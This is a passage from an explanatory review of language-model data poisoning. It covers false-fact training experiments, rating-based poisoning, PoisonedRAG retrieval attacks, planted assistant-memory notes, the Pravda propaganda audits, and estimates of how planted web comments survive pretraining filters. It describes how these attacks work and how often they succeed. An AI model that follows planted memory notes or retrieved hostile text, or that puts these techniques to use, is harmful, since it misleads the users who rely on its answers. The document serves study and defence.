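The researchers took the answers from the model's probabilities, not from text it wrote:

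$$p_j = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(S_j) - \ell(S_j^c)\big]\Big)$$

$S_j$ is the group of four cities in question $j$, and $S_j^c$ is the other four. The term $\ell(S)$ is the log-probability of the answer "true" minus that of "false" when the question is about group $S$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The answer counts as yes if $p_j$ is at least 0.5. Subtracting $\ell(S_j^c)$ cancels any general tendency of the model to answer "true".

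They also tested each model with direct probes, which give the model the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital and compare the probabilities it assigns to the true and false cities as the next words.

### A false answer that rarely decides the game

The main results come from models that had read 1,000 false statements per country:

| Model | Direct probes favouring the false capital | False capital picked, control → poisoned | Game accuracy, control → poisoned |
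|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

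The poisoned models favoured the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct probes, but in the game they picked it only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. Someone who judged the damage by the probes alone would greatly overestimate how often the false fact changed a decision.

The game's tolerance of single errors explains only part of the gap. On individual questions that separate the two capitals, the poisoned version of the smallest model gave the answer that fits the false capital 42% of the time, against 27–29% for clean models. Most of the false fact's effect was therefore gone before the rule combined the answers. One likely reason is that the game's questions, unlike the direct probes, do not resemble the training statements. The models may have learned to complete sentences like those statements more firmly than they learned the fact itself.

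In a further experiment that supports this, Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B for the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models used the false capital's currency or continent on 1 of 231 questions when they had only to give the answer, and on 63 when they had to name the capital first. One model correctly gave Chile's currency as the peso, but wrote Berlin and then the euro when it had to name the capital first. Very few questions passed the researchers' stricter checks, so the experiment shows that a false fact can spread in this way but doesn't establish how often it does.

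All these results come from heavy poisoning. In the runs with the two smallest models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, tens of thousands of times the share that Alber and colleagues used. The training data also included 465 true statements about each targeted country, so the results depended on the balance of true and false statements. Just over half of the probes favoured the false capital with 500 false statements per country, and all of them did with 1,000.

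### Changes that a correct answer can hide

A model can also pass a direct test of a fact and still make wrong decisions that depend on it. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (each case is one country in one training run), so those facts would have passed a direct test. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model's choice in the game changed from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards involved facts that had passed. Two clean models differed in this way on only about three such boards.

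A probe records which of two cities the model assigns the higher probability, but not the size of the gap. Among the facts that passed, the true capital was about 100 million times as likely per token as the false one after clean training, but only about 1.2 times as likely after poisoning. With a gap that small, a slightly different question could easily reverse the order.

A model can also score the true answer higher in a probe and still write the false one. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 17 false statements about capitals when asked to name a city, and the true capital had scored higher in 10 of those cases. The reverse did not happen in any of the three models tested. Passing a direct probe therefore shows only that the model scores the right answer above one particular wrong answer, in that wording.

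Game accuracy fell in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, and in seven of them the drop was larger than the rise in picks of the false capital. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3, so the other 16 points came from picks of cities unrelated to the poisoned data.

Mixed answers like those in the Oslo example can account for some of these errors. Qwen2.5-0.5B got worse at questions that put Paris and Berlin in different groups, where its accuracy fell from 69% to 55%, but slightly better at questions that put them in the same group. In a separate run with fewer false statements, Gemma got worse at both kinds, and its accuracy on same-group questions fell from 89% to 70%. The false fact cannot explain the drop on same-group questions, because their correct answer is the same for both capitals. The poison seems to have damaged Gemma's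 ability to answer this type of question.

### How much of a benchmark loss to blame on poison

Tian and Rizoiu used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, to test whether training on false facts also harms a model's general ability. They trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B on statements that the capital of Spain is Beijing, and a control version on statements that it is Madrid. In a second pair, the poisoned version was trained on statements that the spleen is on the right side of the body, and the control on statements that it is on the left.

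| Training subject and test format | Original model | Truthful training | False training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| Spleen | 77.4% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Capital of Spain, with five worked examples in each prompt | 72.1% | 73.2% | 72.1% |

The model that learned about Beijing scored 4.39 points below the original. A study that compared only those two models would conclude that one false fact about Spain had spoiled answers in algebra and anatomy. But the model that learned about Madrid lost almost as much. With $\text{Acc}$ for accuracy and the subscripts 0, $C$ and $P$ for the original, clean and poisoned models, the fall has two parts:

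$$\text{Acc}_P - \text{Acc}_0 = \underbrace{(\text{Acc}_C - \text{Acc}_0)}_{-4.08} + \underbrace{(\text{Acc}_P - \text{Acc}_C)}_{-0.31}$$

The first part comes from the extra training, because models often lose some of what they knew when they train for long on a narrow set of new text, true or false. Only the second part can be due to the text being false, and it was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 0.24, so false text may still cause a small general loss.

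The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake, which is to miss harm by comparing the poisoned model only with the original. When the prompts included worked examples, those two models scored the same, but the truthfully trained model improved and scored 1.16 points higher than the poisoned one, a statistically significant difference. The researchers ran this test after seeing the first results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

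One control may not be enough either. In a repeat of the capital experiment with a different random seed, the poisoned model scored 10.4 points higher than its control. This was because the control did unusually badly, at 61%, not because the false statements about Spain had improved the poisoned model. The intervals account for random variation in the choice of questions but not in training, where it was much larger here.

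The benchmark also barely tested the planted falsehood. Only six of its 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and two of those concern its location. The poisoned model answered both correctly, although it chose the wrong side on all 12 of the researchers' own questions about location. A steady benchmark score is good evidence against a large general loss in performance, but it can't rule out a false fact that few of its questions test.

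### An arson story without its number

During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people for a range of fire offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu used the posts to poison a language model, although the people who wrote them had not intended that.

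The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other versions on corrected passages or neutral text. They trained each version three times and asked each resulting model for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, which gave 36 answers per version. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 answers from the models trained on the false posts, three from those trained on corrected passages and one from those trained on neutral text. The three models trained on the false posts each gave between two and eight false answers out of 12.

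Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a fact-checker who searched for "183" would have missed the other eight. Some of those reported 13 or 133 arrests.

To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers wrote new passages that changed the number and the wording separately. Each percentage comes from 12 answers:

| Passage in training | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving the number 183 |
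|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 42% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

The model learned the story from the false wording even when the number was right. Checking the figures in a training document would therefore not have been enough to prevent this.

The false number also led to wrong decisions. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people the police had charged, and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Between an early stage of training and the end, the models trained on false posts went from answering 183 in 22 of 48 replies to only 3. But the share of wrong decisions rose from 81% to 90%, because many replies had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds.

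The false posts did not cause all of those errors. At the end of training, the models that had read only neutral text were wrong in 71% of decisions, and those that had read the corrected passages were wrong in 50%. No version answered 24. The false posts made a weak model worse at a question it already mostly could not answer.

### Correcting the fact

An operator who discovers that a model has learned a false fact might try to remove it with more training. Tian and Rizoiu compared two ways of doing this on Qwen2.5-1.5B models that had learned false capitals. The first was to train the model on more text that didn't mention the countries concerned. In one study, the false city appeared in 121 of 165 answers before this extra training and in 146 after it. Such training does not remove what the model has already learned, at least over runs of this length.

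Training on the true statements worked much better on direct probes. In one study, where false statements had replaced all the true ones about the target countries, the corrected models favoured the true capital 96.4–100% of the time. But their average accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random, while clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

The models' answers to the game's questions had become almost random. They answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct. Even when the true and false capitals were in the same group, they were right only 39% of the time, compared with 86% for the corrected clean models. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which they picked on only 25 of 825 boards.

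Before correction, these poisoned models had scored between 81% and 94% in the game, so the correction ruined decisions that had been mostly sound. This happened only in models that had been poisoned. The cause is unknown.

This collapse occurred in all three runs, but with one small model and one kind of fact. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test nine combinations of model and fact but dropped six because the clean models could not play the game well enough. In the remaining Llama combination, correction also damaged the clean models, so the loss could not be attributed to the poison.

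The result was milder when the false statements were added to the true ones instead of replacing them. Correction again restored the fact, and game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, with no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models. False claims on the web usually appear alongside true ones, so this version is closer to what a developer would face.

Putting the facts in the prompt avoids retraining. When the researchers gave the bushfire models a correct account of the legal categories, none of 12 answers from the poisoned models claimed there had been arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. The models' weights don't change, so this helps only when the operator knows which fact needs correcting.

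## Deployed systems that learn from or store what outsiders send

Tian and Rizoiu stopped their poisoned models from repeating the arson story by putting a correct account in the prompt. An attacker can likewise make an unpoisoned model give false answers by adding text to its prompt. Many deployed systems copy text written by outsiders into the inputs of later requests, and others update their weights from what users send. In both cases, outsiders keep supplying data after the developer has finished testing the model.

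### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users making a system worse after its release, but much about it remains undisclosed. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but had overlooked this attack. He didn't say what the vulnerability was, or whether Tay's model had changed between its launch and its removal.

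The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that users could tweet "repeat after me" at Tay and it would repost the rest of their message. Copying a message this way involves no learning. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting people and later generated offensive remarks of its own.

Those remarks could have come from weights or stored phrases that changed as users talked to Tay, which would be poisoning. They could also have come from earlier messages in the same conversation, or from the data Microsoft trained Tay on before launch. Someone could have told these explanations apart by asking Tay the same harmless questions from a new account in the first hour and again in the last. Lee's statement includes no such comparison and no count of the offensive posts.

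Lee did write that Microsoft expected Tay to improve through more interaction. The News-Letter also quoted a description of Tay, according to which the experience would become more personalised the more a user chatted. That would fit a system that adapts to each user separately. The public record shows only that outsiders could make Tay post offensive text. It is weak evidence that some users' messages changed the answers others received, although Tay often appears in lists of poisoning attacks.

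### False reports to Gmail

Attackers have tried to poison Gmail's spam classifier, which learns partly from users who report messages as spam or not spam. Elie Bursztein, who worked on fighting abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

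Nelson and colleagues studied a filter that was retrained weekly on mail that included hostile messages correctly labeled as spam. In the Gmail attempts, the labels were false, and the attackers wanted to get spam delivered rather than legitimate mail blocked. Bursztein's account is good evidence that attackers try this, but it doesn't show how well it works because he did not report how much extra spam got through.

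Bursztein advises preventing a small group from supplying a large fraction of the training data, for instance by limiting how many examples each user can contribute. If a million users send one honest report each and 200 hostile accounts send 5,000 each, half of the reports are hostile. With a limit of ten per account, the hostile reports fall to 2,000, or about 0.2% of the total, and the attacker would need 100,000 accounts to send a million. Bursztein notes that people sell accounts on black markets, so a limit makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

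He also recommends that operators run a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before it takes over, and refuse to launch it if it fails on a fixed set of curated examples. That set has the same weakness as the quiz set in Reject On Negative Impact: it can reveal damage only to the kinds of mail it contains. Comparing the two versions on live traffic can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but somebody has to decide whether each change is damage or an improvement.

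### Ratings that change a model for everyone

Chatbot companies collect ratings too, usually as a thumbs up or down on an answer, and some use them in post-training. A user who rates answers has less control than a spammer who writes whole messages, because the model writes the text being rated. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ratings alone could make a model later give a false claim to all its users.

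Their main training method compares the model being updated with the original one. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it computes

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the updated model gives this answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability. Training raises $r$ for answers that users liked and lowers it for answers they disliked. A malicious user can therefore strengthen only an answer that the model already gives some of the time. The simulated attacker got the model to produce a false statement in some of its replies, and approved of it when it appeared.

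The researchers used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and trained it on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. They then gave the model a choice between a true statement and the planted one, without the attacker's prompts:

| Planted content | False option chosen, before | False option chosen, after |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag" | 5% | 51–65% |
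| False financial news | 34% | 81% |

The range for the invented animal covers two versions of the attack. An attacker who could write training examples directly reached 97%, so being limited to ratings weakened the effect but didn't prevent it. The harm was targeted, since the model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark stayed about the same.

With false news, 100 poisoned ratings still gave a rate of 73% when mixed with 10,000 honest ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, as Souly and colleagues found for triggers. Hillel's team suggests that honest ratings do little to counteract the poisoned ones because most of them push the model in unrelated directions.

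The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers had the model answer an open question, such as what a wag is, in its own words. For the invented animal and the false news, the model went back to its old answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. A test with two fixed options therefore shows a much larger effect than a person asking an ordinary question would see, as the direct probes did in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments.

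Insecure code was the exception. After training on 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote programs that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. When given two options, the model chose the insecure program 53% of the time, which is close to chance, so the open-ended result is more worrying.

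A second training method, direct preference optimisation, gave much smaller effects, about 11% with fixed options and 5% with open questions. The researchers overstate these effects by calling them comparable to the main results. They also simulated all the feedback and let the attacker supply a tenth of it in most runs. A company that limited each user's contribution, as Bursztein advises, would force the attacker to use many accounts.

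### One poisoned document in a retrieval store

The weights need not change at all if the system looks things up. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, published the early result on poisoned retrieval stores. In one of their examples, the attacker wants a system to answer "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" with "Tim Cook". A poisoned document has to pass through four steps:

1. Storage. The attacker edits a Wikipedia page or publishes a web page, and the operator collects it along with millions of others. A program called an encoder turns each text $T_i$ into a list of numbers, $f_T(T_i)$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
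2. Search. A user asks the question $Q$, perhaps months later. The system turns it into numbers as well and gives every stored text a score, $S(Q,T_i) = \text{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i)\big)$, which measures how similar the two lists are. It keeps the $k$ texts with the highest scores.
3. Input. The software copies those $k$ texts into the model's input next to the question.
4. Answer. The model reads the false statement and repeats it.

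The attack fails if the search doesn't return the document, or if the model reads it and still gives the right answer. A document that only restates the question would be easy to find but would contain no false claim for the model to repeat.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in a store of 2,681,468 legitimate ones. On one set of questions, the system gave the answer the attacker wanted 97% of the time. The simulated attacker couldn't see the stored texts, query the model or inspect the search program.

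Five texts are about 0.0002% of that store, but the model reads only the texts retrieved for the question. If a system retrieves five texts and three of them are poisoned, 60% of what the model reads about the question is poisoned, whether the store holds two thousand texts or two million. Unpoisoned texts help only if they score high enough to be among the five retrieved, and the hot dog article had no such competitors.

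A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limited the attacker to only one text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks on several data sets.

An operator may not notice the problem from the usual quality scores. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) points out that common evaluation tools check whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text, not whether that text is true. The answer "Tim Cook" would score well if the retrieved document named him.

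### Lost accuracy and obedience to the attacker

The 97% in *PoisonedRAG* is an attack success rate, the share of target questions that got the attacker's answer. It doesn't measure how much worse the system became at the user's task. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. After someone plants hostile text, it answers 60 correctly, gives the attacker's answer to 25 and gets 15 wrong in other ways. The attack success rate is 25%, but accuracy has fallen by 30 points because the hostile text also caused other errors.

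The two measures can also differ in the other direction. An assistant might summarise an article perfectly and add an advertisement that the article's author planted. The attack has then succeeded, even though the summary would pass a test of its quality. To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter has to run the same tasks with and without the hostile text and record both measures.

Yang, Ma and Du (*RAGStress*, 2026) measured accuracy on the user's task with no documents, clean documents and corrupted documents. They turned the test questions of MMLU, the exam that Tian and Rizoiu used, into short reference articles, each stating the correct answer. They then had Claude 3 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, write 12 corrupted versions of each article. They tested five models on 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, and the search returned five documents each time.

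Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, changed the most dramatically:

| What the model read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No documents | 42.3% |
| Clean documents | 98.6% |
| Documents with a false answer | 27% |

The model's accuracy was about 72 points lower with the false documents than with clean ones, and about 15 points lower than with no documents. The 72-point drop is the damage to a system whose users rely on retrieval. The 15-point drop means that the operator would have done better to switch retrieval off. Since MMLU questions have four options, the 27% accuracy with false documents is hardly better than guessing.

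Both comparisons come from an unusually severe test. The clean articles contained the answers to the test questions, which few real collections do, and in the corrupted conditions the search could return only corrupted documents, so no accurate text contradicted them. The test was milder in one respect, because Yang and colleagues imitated ordinary errors such as outdated pages and didn't choose the wording to do as much harm as possible. The results therefore show how far a model will follow false documents once it reads them, but not how often an attacker could get a model to read them.

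Documents that asserted a wrong answer did much more harm than documents with wrong numbers or irrelevant filler. When a document is useless, the model can still use what it learned in training. Documents with false or contradictory claims overturned between 25% and 72% of the answers that models had got right with clean documents. A model's score without any documents did not predict how well it would resist corrupted ones, so an operator can't assume that a more knowledgeable model is safer.

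A more realistic store mixes good and bad documents. Yang and colleagues tested one in which corrupted versions outnumbered clean ones by 12 to 1 and made up about 79% of the search results. They warn against treating accuracy on such a mixture as the worst case, because a system can do reasonably well on it and still fail badly when every retrieved document is false. An attacker who targets a single question tries to make that happen by filling the top results for it with false documents.

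### Notes that outlast the conversation

Persistent memory can also let outside text affect an assistant's later outputs, but a stored note usually affects only one person. Microsoft (2026) found companies using such notes for advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened a visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt already typed in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

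If the assistant complies, it saves a note that remains after the conversation ends. Weeks later, the same person asks the assistant to recommend a supplier. The software adds the saved notes to the model's input, and the model may favour the company as a result. Unlike a retrieved web page, which reaches the model as somebody else's text, the saved note looks like a preference that the user has expressed, and memory is meant to make the model follow such preferences.

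Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Some prompts inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install.

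These figures measure attempts, not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted note is hypothetical.

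Measuring the harm would take the same kind of comparison, with and without the note, and someone would still have to judge whether the new recommendations were worse. A supplier that plants a note in an assistant's memory may still be a good choice, but the user has lost an impartial comparison. The damage is clearer for health or financial questions, where a biased answer may leave out a risk.

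### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to feed hostile text to chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites (unrelated to the newspaper Pravda) that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic argued in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that the network may be meant to get chatbots to repeat its material.

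The claim became widely known through an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The questions covered 15 false stories the network had spread, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. NewsGuard also wrote that 3.6 million propaganda articles from 2024 were now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. The network published that many articles, but nobody has shown that more than a small fraction of them affected an answer.

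*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed reply in a Harvard journal on misinformation, tested four chatbots with 13 questions in April 2025. It repeated each question four times in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of them (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers, and only four of those used them to support the false claim.

All 34 came from narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable sources that a search returns poor ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

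The reply also has weaknesses. Three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same kind of answer when the researchers repeated a question, so the 416 answers provide much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. The researchers call their study preliminary and say they can't fully rule out that some false answers were hallucinations.

More recent audits have covered more than Pravda. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions deliberately chosen from data voids. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian group, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reported.

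| Audit | Questions about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False stories spread by Pravda | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Pravda claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | 5% of 416 answers supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | About one in six of 3,000 answers supported the claim |
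| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) of 128 answers each repeated the claim |

The percentages differ partly because the audits chose different questions and counted different things. An answer that repeats a claim in order to dispute it counts in the last row but not in the second row. The Global Disinformation Index reports that Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. That is about 34% of all Mistral's answers and 20% of all Claude's. These rates are still high, but they apply only to questions chosen because good sources were missing. None of the figures measures how likely an ordinary user is to receive propaganda.

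One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The researchers asked Mistral eight times, and its answers ranged from "no evidence" to stating the claim as settled fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation. A reader of Claude's answer would have learned something true about the evidence, even though Claude had read Russian state outlets such as TASS and Sputnik, which the researchers never saw Mistral do.

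The two explanations are compatible, because a propaganda campaign can plant a page that then reaches a chatbot's answer through a data void. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, likewise attributes some failures to narratives that drift into search results and others to deliberate manipulation. Even the reply to NewsGuard acknowledges that people can create data voids on purpose, for instance by inventing an event that newspapers have no reason to mention. But its evidence counts against the stronger claim that Pravda has shifted chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects.

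Most of these chatbots can search the web, so it is also unclear whether any of this material has changed a model's weights. Auditors could test this by asking the same questions with search switched off. The material could still reach a model through training, because DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources, and many developers train models on Wikipedia.

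### Deleting an entry or retraining a model

Poisoning is easiest to undo when the injected data is stored as text. Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's saved memories and remove any they don't recognise. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they can delete single entries or turn memory off. The model then generates its next answer without the deleted text, and its behaviour is otherwise unchanged. The operator of a private retrieval store can likewise delete a poisoned document, then ask the same question again to check that the problem is fixed.

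Finding the entry is harder. A note that calls a website a trusted source looks like something the user might have written, and few people remember a button they clicked weeks ago. Clearing the whole memory avoids the search but also removes the useful notes. If an assistant used the planted note to write a report, and somebody saved that report in the company's retrieval store, deleting the note won't remove the claim from the report.

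An operator can block a page on the open web but can't delete it. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the block, listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers. With it, they appeared for only one. But about as many answers still agreed with the false claims (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference). Other sites may carry the same claim, and blocking its known sources doesn't add a reliable source that contradicts it.

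Poisoned ratings change the model's weights, so the company running it has no single entry to delete. If it has kept the previous version of the model, it can restore that quickly. In Hillel and colleagues' main set-up, restoring it would remove the effect of 200 poisoned ratings along with the benefit of 1,800 honest ones. To keep the honest ratings, the company would have to identify the poisoned ones and repeat the update without them. It would also have to redo any later updates made before it noticed the problem, and it may well notice late, because the score on the general benchmark hardly changed.

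If the poison was in the pre-training data, there may be no clean earlier version to restore. The developer can train a new model without the poison or try to correct the old one with further training. Further training nearly removed one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors but hardly repaired Shan and colleagues' image model. Tian and Rizoiu found that correcting a fact can also ruin decisions that depend on it, so the developer has to test those decisions as well as the fact.

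A single attack can also require both kinds of repair. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim from a poisoned web page, a user gives the answer a thumbs up, and the company trains its next model on that rating. Before the update, deleting the page would have been enough. Afterwards, the claim may also be in the model's weights, and the company will have to find the rating too.

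## What web-data filtering does to injected text before training

Removing poisoned data from a trained model is expensive, so developers prefer to keep it out. They filter web pages before pre-training, though mainly to remove junk. Souly and colleagues skipped this step and put their poisoned documents straight into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much poisoned text would get past the filters.

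The researchers studied comments because a comment lets a stranger add text to someone else's web page. To avoid harming real websites, they copied pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, and replaced the comments in the copies with planted text. They then processed the copies with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open data set for training language models.

### From web page to training text

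A program called a crawler collects the pages by following links and saving the source code of each page it finds. A second program extracts the readable text and throws away menus, buttons and code. The text then goes through three kinds of filter, each of which keeps or discards the whole page:

- Rule-based filters discard pages from blocked addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols.
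- The language filter keeps a page only if a small classifier gives it a probability of more than 65% of being English, and if it contains at least two very common English words.
- The quality filter is another classifier, which scores the page's writing. The pass mark depends on the topic.

Graf and colleagues also removed duplicate pages, which made no difference to their results. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true or who wrote it.

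### 190,000 attempts for 250 documents

In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The planted comments were short questions with answers, 37.5 words long on average. The table follows a million attempts to plant one, each on a page picked at random from the crawl:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Attempts still alive |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The extracted text includes the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
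| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three stages together let 5.5% of the pages through, so the chance that one attempt succeeds is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times \underbrace{0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471}_{0.055} \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its measured stages multiply to the lower figure. At 0.13%, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training set, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

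Most of those attempts would end immediately because the page has no comments. The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which is easy to do with automation.

Real websites would probably be harder for an attacker to use. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found only 23% accepted a comment from someone without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need more than 800,000 attempts, assuming they pass the filters as often as other pages. The estimate also leaves out moderators who delete comments and spam protection that isn't visible in a page's source code.

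Getting 250 documents into the data also may not be enough to plant a working backdoor. A planted comment contains only about 50 tokens, surrounded by a page of unrelated text, whereas each of Souly and colleagues' documents contained several hundred tokens of gibberish. Neither study tested whether 250 such comments would work.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber Wikipedia's, which make up 0.067% of Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try to inject text into every page in the crawl to reach that total.

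### Filters that barely distinguish hostile comments

The filters stopped 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also stopped 92.8% of the pages with their original comments. That second figure would be their false positive rate if they were used as a test for poison. Graf and colleagues conclude that replacing a natural comment with a hostile one had no significant effect on a page's chance of passing the filters.

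Suppose a million pages with comments reach the filters, and 10,000 of them (1%) carry a planted comment. The filters keep 550 of the poisoned pages and about 71,300 of the others. The number of poisoned pages falls by 94.5%, but their share of all pages falls only from 1% to 0.77%.

Filtering protects against some attacks better than others. A backdoor with a rare trigger depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, so filtering forces the attacker to post about 18 times as many comments as he would otherwise need. Filtering protects much less against a false claim that has to compete with honest text on the same subject, because it removes the honest text too.

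A planted comment has little effect on whether a page passes the filters because they score the whole page, and the comment is a small part of it. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. More than half of the pages that pass the rule-based filters then fail the language filter, regardless of their comments. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

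### Adverts and rewritten pages

Advertisers also pay to put text on other people's pages, but their adverts fared much worse than comments. Graf and colleagues looked at more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A visitor's browser fills the slot by running a small program after the page arrives, but Common Crawl saves the page without running the program.

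Some crawlers do run these programs, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with such a crawler. Most of the slots now contained adverts, but usually in a separate frame whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but this was only links that Google had generated and stray code, with nothing written by an advertiser. Adverts therefore fail to get injected text into training data because of how websites load them, not because of filtering.

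Some developers add another step after filtering, in which a language model rewrites web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had already passed every filter. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and then checked what was left of the poison:

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Pages where it survived |
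|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
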